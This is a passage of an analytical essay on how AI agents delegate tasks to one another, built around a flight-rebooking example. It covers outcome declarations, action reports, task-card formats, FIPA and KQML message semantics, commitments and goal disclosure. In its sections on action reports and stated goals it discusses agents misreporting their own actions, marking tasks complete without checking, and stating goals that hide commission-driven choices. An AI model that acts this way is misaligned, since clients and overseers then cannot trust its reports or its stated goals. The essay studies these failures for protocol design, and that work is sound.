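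The outcome of a research task is harder to declare than that of a booking. If she asks whether Lisbon would suit next year's company conference, she cannot describe the right answer in advance because she does not know it yet. She can declare the question, the form of the answer, a budget and a deadline, but a report could meet all of these requirements and still reach the wrong conclusion. The agent's actions also matter more than in a booking, because a reader who does not know which hotels it contacted cannot judge its claim that none had enough rooms.

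*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a software project in which the author gave an AI model a goal, a template and permission to pursue the goal by any means that the template's method allowed. Within a few hours the model produced a repository with a database design, checking tools and six decision records. By the author's convention, a decision record contains the options, a recommendation, the reasons for it, the model's confidence and what would prove the recommendation wrong. Each of the six also included an open question for the author. This is one person's account of one afternoon, but it suggests that for open-ended work an agent can usefully report its decisions, which are fewer than its actions and easier to dispute.

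Some goals have a test that only a person can apply. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of designing a compelling logo, which needs a human judge and several rounds of feedback. The outcome is still a set of acceptable final states, those the employee would approve of, but the remote agent cannot run the test itself, and the employee may change her mind between rounds. An agent that works towards her approval also has a reason to make the logo look good in the presentation, which is a slightly different aim from making a good logo.

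In other requests, the person cares how the task is done. The employee might want to go by train because her firm is cutting its emissions, or want her assistant to cancel through the company's booking portal so the finance department sees the cancellation. Armesto and Kolb mention a software patch that passes every test but fails review because the developer used tools that left no log.

These requests expose a weakness in the formal distinction. A state can include its own history, so "the employee has travelled by train" describes a state of the world, and anyone can rewrite any instruction as an outcome, even "click the blue button". The difference between outcomes and instructions is therefore one of degree, in how many sequences of actions each allows. Declaring that the employee should be in Lisbon by 12:30 allows thousands of acceptable sequences, declaring that she should arrive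 by train allows far fewer, and the instruction to click the blue button allows one. A client can decide how much choice to leave for each part of a job, and it should leave little where the principal cares about the method.

### The case for declaring outcomes

The client often knows too little to choose good steps. The employee's assistant cannot see which airlines the travel agent can book with, which fares it has negotiated or what it has learned about missed connections. If the assistant specifies the steps, the travel agent has to ignore this knowledge or disobey. Declaring an arrival time instead lets the travel agent use what it knows.

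The same freedom led to the cancelled Friday flight. Constraints are the obvious remedy, and Foster would enforce the important ones outside the agent, with a smaller, more predictable program that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides. For example, a payment service could refuse any charge above 600 euros. This works well for limits that somebody thought of, but otherwise the client has to rely on the remote agent's sense of what people normally want. A job with many possible side effects therefore justifies a narrower list of permitted actions.

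Declaring the outcome also helps when a step fails. Suppose the travel agent is told to book a particular flight, and the last seat sells while it is paying. With only that instruction, it can try again or give up, but if the request also includes the traveler's 12:30 landing deadline, it can look for another flight.

An agent that can always find another way to reach its goal may keep trying for too long. It might try a fourth airline, then a flight to Porto and a taxi, while the bill for its own work grows. Foster notes that existing software has no standard way to express when an agent should abandon a goal. The client can at least set a deadline and a budget for the search. In Sharma and Shah's example, a plan also includes instructions to retry once after a failure, then use another provider, then ask a person.

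Finally, a declared outcome gives the client something to check the result against. Without one, the assistant can only judge whether a booking looks reasonable, so it could miss that an 11:50 arrival is on the wrong day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* goes further and makes delegation conditional on having a way to verify the outcome, an approach it calls contract-first decomposition.

The remote agent may also aim at a written test and neglect everything the client left out of it. But unspoken expectations leave out at least as much, and writing them down in advance stops either side from adjusting the standard once the result is known. With a written test, the employee would still have lost her Friday flight, but the assistant could have seen that its own list of criteria was at fault and improved it before the next trip.

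### The case for reporting actions

The outcome does not show what else changed. An honest report of the Lisbon job would include "cancelled the Friday booking", so the assistant could act before the seat home sold out. This is the main reason to ask for action reports even from an agent that delivers every declared outcome.

A client reading a full report may miss the one cancellation among 200 searches. Full reports can also expose how a travel company ranks fares, which A2A's designers wanted to protect. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into those that read information, those that write changes to an outside system, and those that communicate with the user. A remote agent could reduce both problems by reporting every write and leaving out its reads and its reasoning. For the Lisbon trip, it might report only one cancellation, one purchase and one refund, and a competitor would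 learn almost nothing from them.

Reports are also useful for audits. A company reviewing a year of bookings may want to know whether its agents asked before upgrading anyone, and the final bookings don't show this.

An agent's report of its own actions is weak evidence, however. In the airline tasks, Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3's claims about its actions matched what it had done in 79% of attempts, compared with 93% for GPT-5 and 96% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. GPT-5 typically erred by promising a change after the customer had confirmed it and then not making it. The researchers caught these errors because they had a complete log of the agents' tool calls. An A2A client has no such log, because the remote agent's tools are hidden from it, so it would have to compare the report with records that the remote agent does not control, such as the airline's booking history and the employee's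 card statement. This works for writes, since a change to an outside system usually leaves a trace there, but it hardly works for reads. For example, the assistant has no independent way to confirm that the travel agent looked at a rival airline.

Liability is another reason. If the employee has to buy a new ticket home, who pays for it may depend on whether the travel agent cancelled the old one by itself, on the assistant's instruction, or at the request of a third agent further down the chain. For this reason, Sharma and Shah would have every consequential action be traceable to a source of authority.

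A developer who expects to pay for admitted mistakes has an incentive to keep its agent's reports vague. Fixed fields make this harder. "Adjusted the itinerary" could describe many different changes, but if a report must give the booking number, the operation and the time, the airline can confirm whether it is correct. A client that receives such a report and does nothing may weaken its own claim, so requiring agents to report also gives clients some duty to read the reports.

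### Experiments on what agents share

A direct test would have the same agents do the same jobs, sharing only goals in one condition and only actions in the other. Most researchers have varied something related instead.

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares five kinds of message that one language-model agent could pass to the next: everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning; a version written without long reasoning; the conclusion alone; a short summary; and the work product alone, such as a plan or critique. In one setup, two agents each received half of the ten paragraphs that came with a question, and neither could reliably answer it alone. In the other, four agents worked in a fixed order as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

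No kind of message was best in both arrangements. Sending only conclusions worked fairly well in the pipeline, where each agent already knew from the order of roles what to do with its input. It worked much worse between the two equal partners, who needed each other's evidence. Sending only the work product often gave the most accurate results between partners, but it used about three times as many tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for a model's work) because the agents no longer had the cues that told them when to stop talking.

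Huang and colleagues then designed a message with three fields: the action the sender took or the receiver should take next, the evidence behind it, and the result. With the largest model they tested, Qwen3-32B, pairs of agents that used this format scored 61.5 out of 100 on the HotpotQA question set and used 4,821 tokens per question. Pairs that shared their whole conversation scored 50.1 and used 8,857 tokens. With the smallest model, agents that debated over several rounds scored almost as well as those that used the new format (69.6 against 69.9) but used twice as many tokens.

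This is good evidence for short, structured action reports that include their grounds. It provides little evidence about outcome declarations, because none of the messages had a field for a goal. The agents did not need one, since all the agents in a team worked for the same researchers on the same question.

Goals seem to matter more when the partners know different things. *CollabSim* (2026) measured how closely agents agreed about the state of their task and about what their partner intended to do. In three of four tasks, they agreed least about intentions. The gap was negligible (0.004) in a trading game where both players could see each other's options, but about 0.05 in two tasks with private information, including one where an agent followed a partner's directions on a map. Agreement about intentions was still fairly high in the map task (0.787), but the pattern fits the Lisbon case,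 in which the travel agent cannot see the employee's calendar.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a small pilot in which four agents played Stag Hunt, a game where everyone gains most by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it without enough partners does badly. The agents, built on four different models, never cooperated when they could not communicate, and cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word. A player who announces "stag" in this game states both its goal and its next action, so the result cannot show which of the two matters more.

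Agents that announce actions are more likely to rely on outdated information than agents that announce goals. Suppose the employee's assistant says it will move the meeting to 16:00, while the travel agent says it will pay extra for an early flight. Each then decides that its own step is unnecessary and drops it. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) describes this failure in trained game-playing agents. When both agents share their intended actions and then adjust, each has adjusted to something the other no longer intends. The paper's solution is to have one agent choose first and the other adapt. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), agents had to find paths through mazes without colliding, and they succeeded less often when they had to keep broadcasting their first intention instead of their latest one. Both results concern intended actions, which change as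 a job proceeds. The employee's goal of being in Lisbon by 12:30 stays the same while the travel agent tries different flights.

Robotics researchers still have a reason to prefer plans. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) argues that a planned path gives a teammate far more information than a single action or a stated goal. This is plausible for robots that share a floor, because their paths determine whether they collide. In *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning*, Yang, Cao and Sartoretti (2023) had robots that were mapping an area share forecasts of their future positions, based on either whole predicted paths or the end points alone. They warn that sharing exact paths can confuse a team when its map keeps changing. The assistant and the travel agent cannot collide, and the order in which the travel agent searches airlines rarely affects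 the assistant.

Agents that aren't told what to share often talk about their actions. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of language-model agents. A larger share of the agents' messages was about their own planned actions, while the people asked more questions. Designers who want agents to exchange goals will probably have to instruct them to do so.

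### Proposed formats for a task card

Several authors have proposed structured descriptions of a single job, which this account calls task cards. Armesto and Kolb's typed intent object is the closest to the Lisbon example, since they also illustrate it with a trip that someone has to rebook after a meeting moves. It has four parts, which they call contracts: what the task means, what evidence the agent may use, what method it may follow and what it has authority to do. Adapted to the employee's request, it might look like this:

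```yaml
task:
  objective: "move the traveller's Thursday flight to Lisbon"
semantic_contract:
  acceptance_criteria:
    - "lands in Lisbon by 12:30 on Thursday"
    - "same cabin, or a change she has approved"
  ambiguity_policy:
    unclear_deadline: "ask"
evidentiary_contract:
  admissible_sources:
    - "her current booking"
    - "seat prices less than 15 minutes old"
procedural_contract:
  workflow: [find_booking, search_flights, hold_seat, change_ticket]
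  rollback: "release_seat"
institutional_contract:
  autonomous_if: "total_price <= 600 && same_cabin"
  escalate_if: "total_price > 600 || cabin_change || other_booking_affected"
```

The last condition would have saved the Friday flight, but only because someone thought to include it. The object also mixes outcome and method, because its workflow is a plan that the client imposes. This limits the freedom that an outcome declaration is supposed to leave the travel agent. That may suit a company with fixed travel procedures, but a client that knows nothing about the travel agent's systems could not sensibly fill in the workflow.

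Sharma and Shah leave the method out of an intent, which has seven parts: the goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and time requirements. The original intent never changes, and any later interpretation becomes a new version. If the travel agent took "arriving by 12:30" to mean the moment the plane lands, the assistant could find the version that introduced that reading. Separating the goal from the success criteria is also useful, because the goal can describe what the employee needs while the criteria give the exact tests.

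Network engineers have used the word "intent" in a similar sense for years. RFC 9315, a 2022 document from the Internet Research Task Force, defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes for a network that an operator declares without specifying how to achieve them. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to networks of agents. It distinguishes six kinds of information that an agent might expose to a network, with separate categories for the objective, the policy limits, and the progress or result.

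On blockchains, an intent describes the transaction a user wants and leaves software to construct it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and proposes a Transaction Intent Schema, a common format for stating such goals unambiguously. Precision matters more there than in travel because nobody can reverse a completed transaction. The paper also proposes a Policy Decision Record, which would let auditors check how a system had applied its rules.

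Other formats come from software engineering and from systems where one developer controls all the agents. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes an Agentic Delegation Policy to accompany a system's ordinary requirements. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), supervising agents divide work into "task units". *ScopeAct* (2026) breaks a job on a mobile phone into small goals, each with a stopping condition, such as a saved expense appearing on the screen.

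| Format | Outcome and its test | Other contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed intent object (Armesto and Kolb) | Objective and acceptance criteria | Evidence, method, authority | Proposal without an empirical test |
| Seven-part intent (Sharma and Shah) | Goal and separate success criteria | Constraints, authority, policies, context, time | Draft architecture with a partial implementation and no benchmark results |
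| Network intent (Li and colleagues) | Task objective or service goal | Identity, capability, context, policy, task state and result | White paper |
| Transaction Intent Schema (Algithami) | Goal of a blockchain transaction | Separate record of policy decisions | Item on a research agenda |
| Agentic Delegation Policy (*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*) | Purpose and assurance | Levels of authority, memory, coordination, later changes | Proposed document for developers |
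| Task unit (*AutoSwarm*) | Goal and expected result | Assigned agent, conditions for handing over | Part of one framework for agent teams |
| Delegation contract (*ScopeAct*) | Small goal and stopping condition | Exact text to enter | Part of one system for operating phones |

The four formats at the top of the table are the most ambitious and the least supported by evidence. The task unit and the delegation contract belong to particular systems, whose designers can make every agent read the fields the same way, but developers A and B could not assume that.

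Armesto and Kolb do describe the experiment needed to test their format. It would give agents jobs in three areas, one of them travel or procurement, and alter one contract at a time, for example by replacing a current travel policy with an old one. It would compare a plain model with the same model given more time to think, better document search, typed contracts, or contracts that are complete by design. The main measures would include how often an agent acts without authority and how long it takes to reach an authorised action. They predict that clearer contracts will help more than extra thinking when a request leaves a lot open, and less when it is already precise. Both are executives at a company that develops related systems, so an independent test would carry more weight.

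## What an agent commits itself to by declaring a goal

A developer can fill in every field of a task card and still not know what it commits anyone to. Suppose the travel agent accepts the Lisbon job and replies, "My goal is to get her to Lisbon by 12:30 on Thursday." This could be a description of what the agent is trying to do, which would be false if the agent is actually trying to sell seats on the airline that pays it commission. It could also be a promise, which the agent would break by not getting her there on time, whatever it was trying to do. Researchers worked out both readings for agents much simpler than today's.

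Both readings draw on speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin worked out in the 1950s and John Searle developed further in the 1960s. According to *Social Aspects*, the theory's central claim is that speaking is an action, just as opening a door is. Someone who says "I'll hold that seat for you" has acted, and the action can fail, for example because the listener does not believe her.

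### Goals as states of mind

FIPA (2002) took the first reading. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* contains 22 types of message and defines them through the sender's beliefs and intentions. When agent $i$ uses "inform" to tell agent $j$ that a statement $\varphi$ is true, these conditions apply:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Precondition:}\quad & B_i\varphi \land \lnot B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi)\\
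\text{Intended effect:}\quad & B_j\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

$B_i\varphi$ means $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi$ means $j$ already believes $\varphi$ or its opposite, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi$ means $j$ is unsure but leans one way. The travel agent may therefore inform the assistant that the 11:50 arrival has a free seat only if it believes this itself and does not think the assistant already believes or leans either way. The message is meant to make the assistant believe it too. Whether the assistant does depends on how far it trusts the travel agent to be sincere and reliable.

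The second half of the precondition rules out some ordinary remarks. An agent that closes a negotiation by repeating the agreed price ("so that's 480 euros") violates it, because the agent knows the other side already believes that is the price.

For "request", where $i$ asks $j$ to perform an action $a$, the conditions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Precondition:}\quad & FP(a)[i\backslash j] \land B_i\,\mathit{Agent}(j,a) \land \lnot B_i\, I_j\,\mathit{Done}(a)\\
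\text{Intended effect:}\quad & \mathit{Done}(a)
\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathit{Done}(a)$ means that the action has just taken place, and $I_j$ means that $j$ intends what follows. The assistant may ask the travel agent to change the ticket if it believes that the travel agent is the one who would make the change, and does not already believe that the travel agent intends to make it. The first term covers any preconditions of the action that concern the assistant's state of mind. The intended effect is the change, but FIPA warns that the sender cannot assume it will happen, because the receiver is independent and may be busy elsewhere.

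Accepting a request creates no obligation in these definitions. FIPA treats "agree" as shorthand for an "inform" message about the sender's own intention:

$$\text{agree}(j, a, \varphi) \equiv \text{inform}(j,\ I_i\,\mathit{Done}(a,\varphi))$$

Here $\varphi$ is a condition that must hold before the action. A travel agent that agrees to change the ticket has reported its intention, and that report can be true even if the ticket never changes. But under FIPA's definition, an agent that intends something stays committed to it until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. A travel agent that would drop the job for a better-paid one does not have the intention in this sense.

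KQML, the older language, lets an agent ask for an outcome directly. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) describes each agent as if it kept a store of beliefs and goals, and defines its goals as the states of its surroundings that it will act to achieve. An "achieve" message asks the receiver to make a sentence true. In the paper's example, one agent asks another to bring a motor to a particular torque without specifying how. The employee's assistant could use "achieve" with the sentence "she has a seat on a flight that lands by 12:30", whereas a FIPA "request" would name an action, such as moving her to the flight that lands at 11:50.

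*A proposal for a new KQML specification*, a later revision, acknowledges a loophole in "achieve" messages, which is that the receiver can always make the requested sentence true by writing it into its own database. The revision therefore reserves "achieve" for sentences that become true through action in the physical world. A remote agent that marks an A2A task "completed" without checking the booking exploits much the same loophole.

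A KQML sender can also label a message "permanent", which guarantees that the sender will never deny the message's meaning. Messages without the label are tentative. A2A has no equivalent, so the assistant cannot tell from a message's format whether a stated goal will still hold the next day.

### Why outsiders cannot check a mental definition

FIPA conceded in an annex that it had not solved the problem of showing that a given agent conforms to its definitions. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* traces the general objection to two computer scientists, Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh, who both raised it in 1998. Singh's argument has five steps:

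1. A communication standard is useless unless someone can test whether an agent complies with it. When an exchange breaks down, the parties need to find out which agent broke the rules.
2. Under a mental definition, compliance depends on what the sender believed and intended.
3. Developers build agents in different ways, and no general method can identify the beliefs and intentions of an arbitrary program from its design and surroundings.
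4. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the sender complied, and has to take the developer's word for it.
5. A standard for agents from different developers should therefore define messages by something that every party can observe.

The third step is the most open to dispute. A developer could give each agent a list labelled "beliefs", but most practical agents have no such list, and two agents with identical lists may behave differently because the rest of their code differs. FIPA allows a simple program's goals to be implicit in its programming assumptions. This gives developers freedom but leaves testers with no specific part of the program to check for a goal.

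A tester could instead infer the goal from behaviour, but a single booking is consistent with many goals. If the travel agent chooses the airline that pays it commission, it may have wanted the commission, or that airline may have had the cheapest seat.

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, concludes that mental definitions do not suit most applications, because most applications involve independent agents of different designs. FIPA's definitions pose a further difficulty in commerce because they assume that senders are sincere. A footnote excludes from the specification's scope agents that might prefer to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information. An agent that negotiates a price for its owner may well prefer to be insincere.

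Wooldridge tried to make definitions based on the sender's internal state testable. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, replaces belief with a notion of knowledge from theoretical computer science. Let $g$ be the state of the whole system, and let $s_i(g)$ be program $i$'s part of it, meaning its position in its code and the contents of its memory. Roughly:

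$$i \text{ knows } \varphi \text{ in } g \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every possible } g' \text{ with } s_i(g') = s_i(g)$$

Suppose the travel agent's memory contains a confirmation code only when the airline has issued a ticket. Whenever the code is in memory, the program knows that the ticket exists, even though no part of it is labelled "belief". A tester can work this out by examining the program.

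Wooldridge also notes that neither KQML nor FIPA's language had messages for committing an agent to a course of action, and he adds two. With "commit", an agent guarantees that it will perform an action before some condition becomes true. With "refrain", it guarantees that it won't perform an action until some condition becomes true. The travel agent could commit to buying the new ticket before Tuesday noon, and refrain from cancelling the old one until it has the new one. An agent uses these messages correctly only if its program ensures that it will keep the guarantees.

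Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, which automatically checks whether a system with a finite number of states meets a logical specification. Both methods could help developers test their own agents, but they don't help a client on A2A because it has no access to the remote agent's code or memory. Wooldridge offered his language as a proof of concept rather than a serious proposal for a standard.

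### Goals as commitments

In the second reading, a declaration creates an obligation, and the sender's state of mind is irrelevant to whether the obligation exists. Auctions already work this way, since the winning bidder owes the price even if she never meant to pay. Researchers write such an obligation as

$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result})$$

which means that if the condition comes true, the debtor owes it to the creditor that the result comes true. In the Lisbon example, the travel agent could make this promise:

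$$
\begin{aligned}
C(&\text{travel agent},\ \text{employee},\\
&\text{she approves the fare by Monday 18:00},\\
&\text{she has the ticket by Tuesday 12:00})
\end{aligned}
$$

"The ticket" here is one for a flight due to land in Lisbon by 12:30 on Thursday, in the same cabin, for at most 600 euros. Six operations make up the life cycle of a commitment:

| Operation | What happens | In the Lisbon example |
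|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | The travel agent sends its offer |
| Discharge | The result comes true | The airline issues the ticket on time |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The travel agent takes back its offer |
| Release | The creditor frees the debtor | The meeting moves online and the employee no longer needs the ticket |
| Assign | The creditor passes the claim to a new creditor | The employee's company takes over her claim against the travel agent |
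| Delegate | The debtor passes the duty to a new debtor | A specialist booking agent takes over the job |

Suppose the travel agent sends the offer on Monday morning. If the employee does not answer by 18:00, the offer lapses and nobody has broken a commitment. If she approves the fare at 15:00, the travel agent owes her the ticket unconditionally. The airline issues it at 09:00 on Tuesday, the assistant finds it in the airline's records, and the commitment ends.

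Suppose she approves the fare, but the travel agent keeps looking for a flight that pays commission, and there is no ticket by noon on Tuesday. The travel agent has violated its commitment. The assistant can establish this from the offer, the approval and the airline's records, without seeing the travel agent's code or how it ranks fares. Commitments therefore fit A2A's principle of treating the remote agent as a closed box, provided that both sides keep their messages.

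The parties also need rules about cancellation, because a promise that the debtor can cancel at will gives the other party little to rely on. For example, the travel agent might be free to withdraw until the employee approves the fare, but after that it could withdraw only if it paid the extra cost of the next suitable flight.

The promise above is for a ticket, but the declared goal was for the employee to arrive in Lisbon by 12:30. A storm could keep her from getting there even if the travel agent did everything right, and few businesses would accept liability for the weather. The sentence "My goal is to get her to Lisbon by 12:30" could commit the travel agent to getting her there on time, making a suitable booking, making a reasonable effort, or only telling the assistant if it gives up. A protocol with a field for goals would have to specify which of these applies.

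A client that declares an outcome may also take on an obligation. If the assistant asks for a ticket that passes certain tests, the travel agent will want to know that the employee will accept and pay for it. That is a second commitment, with the employee as debtor. Without it, the employee could change her mind after the travel agent had paid the airline.

Developers could do this with a message syntax compatible with FIPA's. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) propose a library of such messages, but define them by their effects on commitments. Their model also includes authorisations, which determine who may perform such acts.

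An agent sends FIPA's "request-when" message to ask another agent to act as soon as a condition becomes true. According to the message's description, the receiver should either refuse the commitment or keep it until the condition becomes true, the sender cancels, or the receiver can no longer honour it and sends a refusal. The formula beside this description contains only the sender's intention.

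### Sincerity and early warning

A travel agent that promises an employee a ticket without intending to buy one has made the same commitment as an honest agent. This protects the employee, because the agent cannot escape the obligation by claiming that it never meant what it wrote. It also looks like a defect, because she cannot tell from the commitment that the agent is insincere, and she would go elsewhere if she knew.

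Commitments can cover factual statements too. If the travel agent tells the assistant that no cheaper seat is available, it can be answerable to the employee for the truth of that statement. She then has a claim if the airline's records show otherwise, without having to prove that the travel agent lied. This works well when money can compensate her, but less well when she misses a meeting that can't be held again, because she needed to know beforehand whether the travel agent was serious.

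A related objection is that the assistant gets no warning before a commitment is broken. The travel agent has violated nothing until noon on Tuesday, and before then the assistant can't tell whether the agent has tried ten airlines or hasn't started. If the assistant could see the travel agent's intentions, it could learn of a problem much sooner.

The parties can reduce this problem by adding commitments with earlier deadlines. The travel agent could promise to reserve a seat by 20:00 on Monday, or to tell the assistant within ten minutes if it stops pursuing a 12:30 arrival. The second promise turns FIPA's idea of a persistent intention into a public duty, but a dishonest agent could break it without anyone noticing until the main deadline. The promise to reserve a seat is the better safeguard, because the assistant may be able to confirm the reservation with the airline. Each extra promise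 means more messages and checking, which may not be worthwhile for a cheap flight.

A client can use the travel agent's commitments to determine what the agent is obliged to do, and its stated intentions to predict what it will do. These predictions are useful only if the agent's statements match its behaviour.

### Stated goals in agents built on language models

It is often unclear what a language-model agent's statement about its goal would have to match, because the goal may come from its instructions or its training. Developer B may have told the travel agent to offer a partner airline first when fares are similar, and the assistant's message then adds the deadline and the budget. If training has also taught the model to write answers that people rate highly, it may tend to sound confident about a flight connection it has not checked.

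The stated goal may also come from neither. A language model can write "My goal is to find you the cheapest fare" because travel agents typically write this, without the sentence having any effect on how it searches. Calling this a lie would be odd, but a client that relied on the statement would be mistaken.

Developer B could test this by giving the travel agent the same flights many times and varying only which airline pays commission. If the bookings change with the commission, the agent is doing something other than looking for the cheapest fare. This test fits the KQML definition of a goal as a state that the agent will act to achieve, and it does not require finding the goal inside the model. However, the client cannot easily run it, because it does not control the commission and would have to pay for the bookings.

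FIPA's logic also assumes that agents are in perfect agreement with their own mental attitudes, so an agent has an intention exactly when it believes it has one. Under this assumption, a sincere statement of a goal cannot be false. Language models may not meet this assumption. A model's description of its own goal is generated like the rest of its output, and it can be wrong even if nothing in the model's instructions or training encourages deception.

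A client also cannot assume that the goal will last as long as FIPA's definition of intention requires. Between calls, a model typically relies on the text the surrounding software passes back to it. If that software shortens a long conversation and drops the sentence about cabin class, the agent may stop following the rule without deciding to abandon it.

In the Stag Hunt pilot described earlier, the agents nearly always cooperated once they could announce a move, which suggests that their announcements usually matched what they did. But players in that game do best when everyone hunts the stag together, so they have little reason to announce one thing and do another, whereas a travel agent on commission may have a reason to.

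The airline tasks that Cao and colleagues reported in 2026 are closer to the Lisbon case. GPT-5 had no obvious reason to mislead a simulated customer, so the changes it promised and never made look like a failure to follow through. The study measured how often a model's claims matched its actions, but those claims included more than promises, so the figures do not show how often agents break promises. Neither experiment gave an agent an incentive to favour one outcome while it declared another.

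These results support treating a model's stated goal as a rough forecast, but they give a client little reason to rely on it when a broken promise would be expensive. A commitment has the advantage that it applies regardless of where the agent's goal came from, or whether it had one. But a program has no money to compensate the employee, so the debtor should be developer B or whichever business runs the travel agent.

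### Delegating a job without the intention behind it

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, likewise insist that someone must be able to trace a group of agents' actions to the parties ultimately responsible for them. Their design uses an international standard for describing organisations and their rules. Agents and people hold three kinds of token: burdens (obligations), permits (permissions) and embargoes (prohibitions). An agent can pass an obligation to another agent, and the system records the whole chain.

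Suppose the travel agent hands the Lisbon job to a specialist booking agent. The specialist could receive a burden to obtain the ticket by Tuesday noon, a permit to spend up to 600 euros, and an embargo on changing the employee's other bookings. If no ticket appears, the record shows which agent had the duty to buy it and which agent passed on that duty.

The employee's intention does not pass down the chain in this way. After her assistant has delegated the booking, she still wants to be at her meeting. The travel agent acquires a duty to her, which it can fulfil without caring about the meeting. Finin and colleagues define "achieve" as a message in which the sender wants the receiver to want to make a sentence true. The receiver may adopt a similar goal, but the sender cannot transfer its own.

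Intentions and commitments end differently when plans change. If the client cancels the meeting on Monday evening, the employee's intention to attend ends at once, but the travel agent must still buy the ticket until the employee releases it from that duty. FIPA's "cancel" message would not do this, because it reports only that the sender no longer intends the action. FIPA notes that even an explicit request to stop leaves the receiver free to carry on. If the message instead released the travel agent from its commitment, the agent would bear the risk of any purchase it made on Tuesday morning.

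An obligation also covers only what its terms include. If airport workers in Lisbon announce a strike for Thursday, the employee would probably want to fly on Wednesday. The specialist could still meet its obligation by buying a ticket for a Thursday flight that is unlikely to leave. The travel agent could reduce this risk by explaining that the deadline exists because of the 14:00 meeting and requiring the specialist to report anything that could make the employee miss it. The explanation alone would help a cooperative specialist choose well, but it would not oblige the specialist to act on it.

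The parties also need to decide whether the travel agent remains responsible for the ticket after it delegates the job. If delegating ended its responsibility, the travel agent could escape a difficult promise by handing it to an agent that is unlikely to keep it. The employee did not choose the specialist and may not know it exists, so it is safer for the travel agent to owe her the ticket until she has it or agrees that the specialist owes it instead.

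## How much of its goals an agent should disclose

Telling a travel agent about the employee's 14:00 meeting helps it choose a good flight, but also reveals that she cannot travel a day later, which a seller could use to charge her more. Most of what an agent could declare about its goals could similarly be used for or against it. Each side must decide what to share before it knows how the other will use it.

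### What each side could reveal

The table runs roughly from the least sensitive item to the most.

| Item | In the Lisbon example | Who gains from disclosure | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A seat on a flight that lands by 12:30 on Thursday | Both sides, since there is no job without it | Hardly anyone |
| Constraints | Same cabin, at most 600 euros | The employee, who gets fewer unsuitable offers | The employee, if offers drift up towards 600 euros |
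| Purpose | A meeting at 14:00 | The employee, if a flight that lands at 12:45 is much cheaper | The employee's firm, if the meeting is confidential |
| Principal | The employee and the firm that pays | The travel agent, which knows whom to bill, and the employee, if her firm has negotiated fares | The employee, if the seller charges large firms more |
| Incentives | Commission from one airline | The employee and the other airlines | The travel agent's business and the airline that pays it |
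| Plan | Which airlines to search, which seat to hold, which tickets to cancel | The employee, who can stop a harmful step | The travel agent's business, if rivals learn its methods |
| Limits in negotiation | The most she would pay, or the least the travel agent would accept | The side that receives the figure | The side that gives it |

The order depends on the case. If the meeting is about a secret takeover, its purpose is more sensitive than anything else on the list.

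The price limit belongs in two rows. When the assistant wrote "Spend at most 600 euros", it stated a constraint, but it also revealed the employee's negotiating limit if 600 euros is the most she would pay. A travel agent that sets its own service fee then has little reason to keep the total much below 600 euros, unless a rival might undercut it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a paper in economic theory, starts from the same concern that a party that learns everything about the other side can set terms the other side is only just willing to accept.

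The assistant could instead declare 450 euros and require the travel agent to ask before spending more. It could also declare no figure and have a payment service refuse any charge above 600 euros, though the travel agent might then waste time on flights that cost 700.

### Three views on how much is enough

A2A's designers, who let an agent hide its memory, tools and reasoning, want agents to disclose only what the task requires. Li and colleagues take a similar view of agent networks. They want an agent to expose its identity, authority, intent and constraints in controlled forms, and they oppose letting a network inspect private content or infer a user's private intentions. The best argument for this view is that nobody can take a disclosure back. The travel agent may also work for the employee's competitors, and once it knows why she is going to Lisbon, her assistant can't control where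 that information goes.

It is hard to decide how much disclosure a task needs. Read narrowly, the task of booking a flight doesn't require a travel agent to reveal its commission, but the client needs to know about the commission to decide how far to trust the booking.

Others would therefore add the purpose of a job and the interests behind it. Tony Bates of Genesys wants companies to know whom a customer's agent represents and what it intends, and Li and colleagues include intent and the principal in their list of what agents may expose. Neither includes incentives, and Bates was speaking for the companies that would receive the information. But a customer's agent would find it just as useful to know the seller's motives. Financial regulators in many countries already make human advisers tell clients about commissions. A client who knows about a bias can correct for it, but only if the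 disclosure is specific. Every travel agent could include a statement as vague as "We may earn commission from partners", but an assistant that reads "5% from this airline and nothing from the others" knows which offers to double-check.

The most demanding view is that agents should also disclose their plans, so that others can foresee harm. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* argues for sharing plans among robots, and Sharma and Shah's design keeps a record of each plan before anyone authorises it. In the Lisbon example, the assistant could have saved the Friday flight if it had seen "cancel the Friday booking" beforehand. A report of the cancellation would have come too late if the airline had already sold the seat. Plans can also reveal conflicts between agents that work for the same person, such as when a hotel agent is about to book a room for the wrong night.

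Full plans, like full action reports, can expose a travel company's methods, and they go out of date whenever a seat sells. The travel agent could mostly avoid both problems by announcing only its purchases, cancellations and changes, shortly before it makes them.

### Why a free declaration may carry little information

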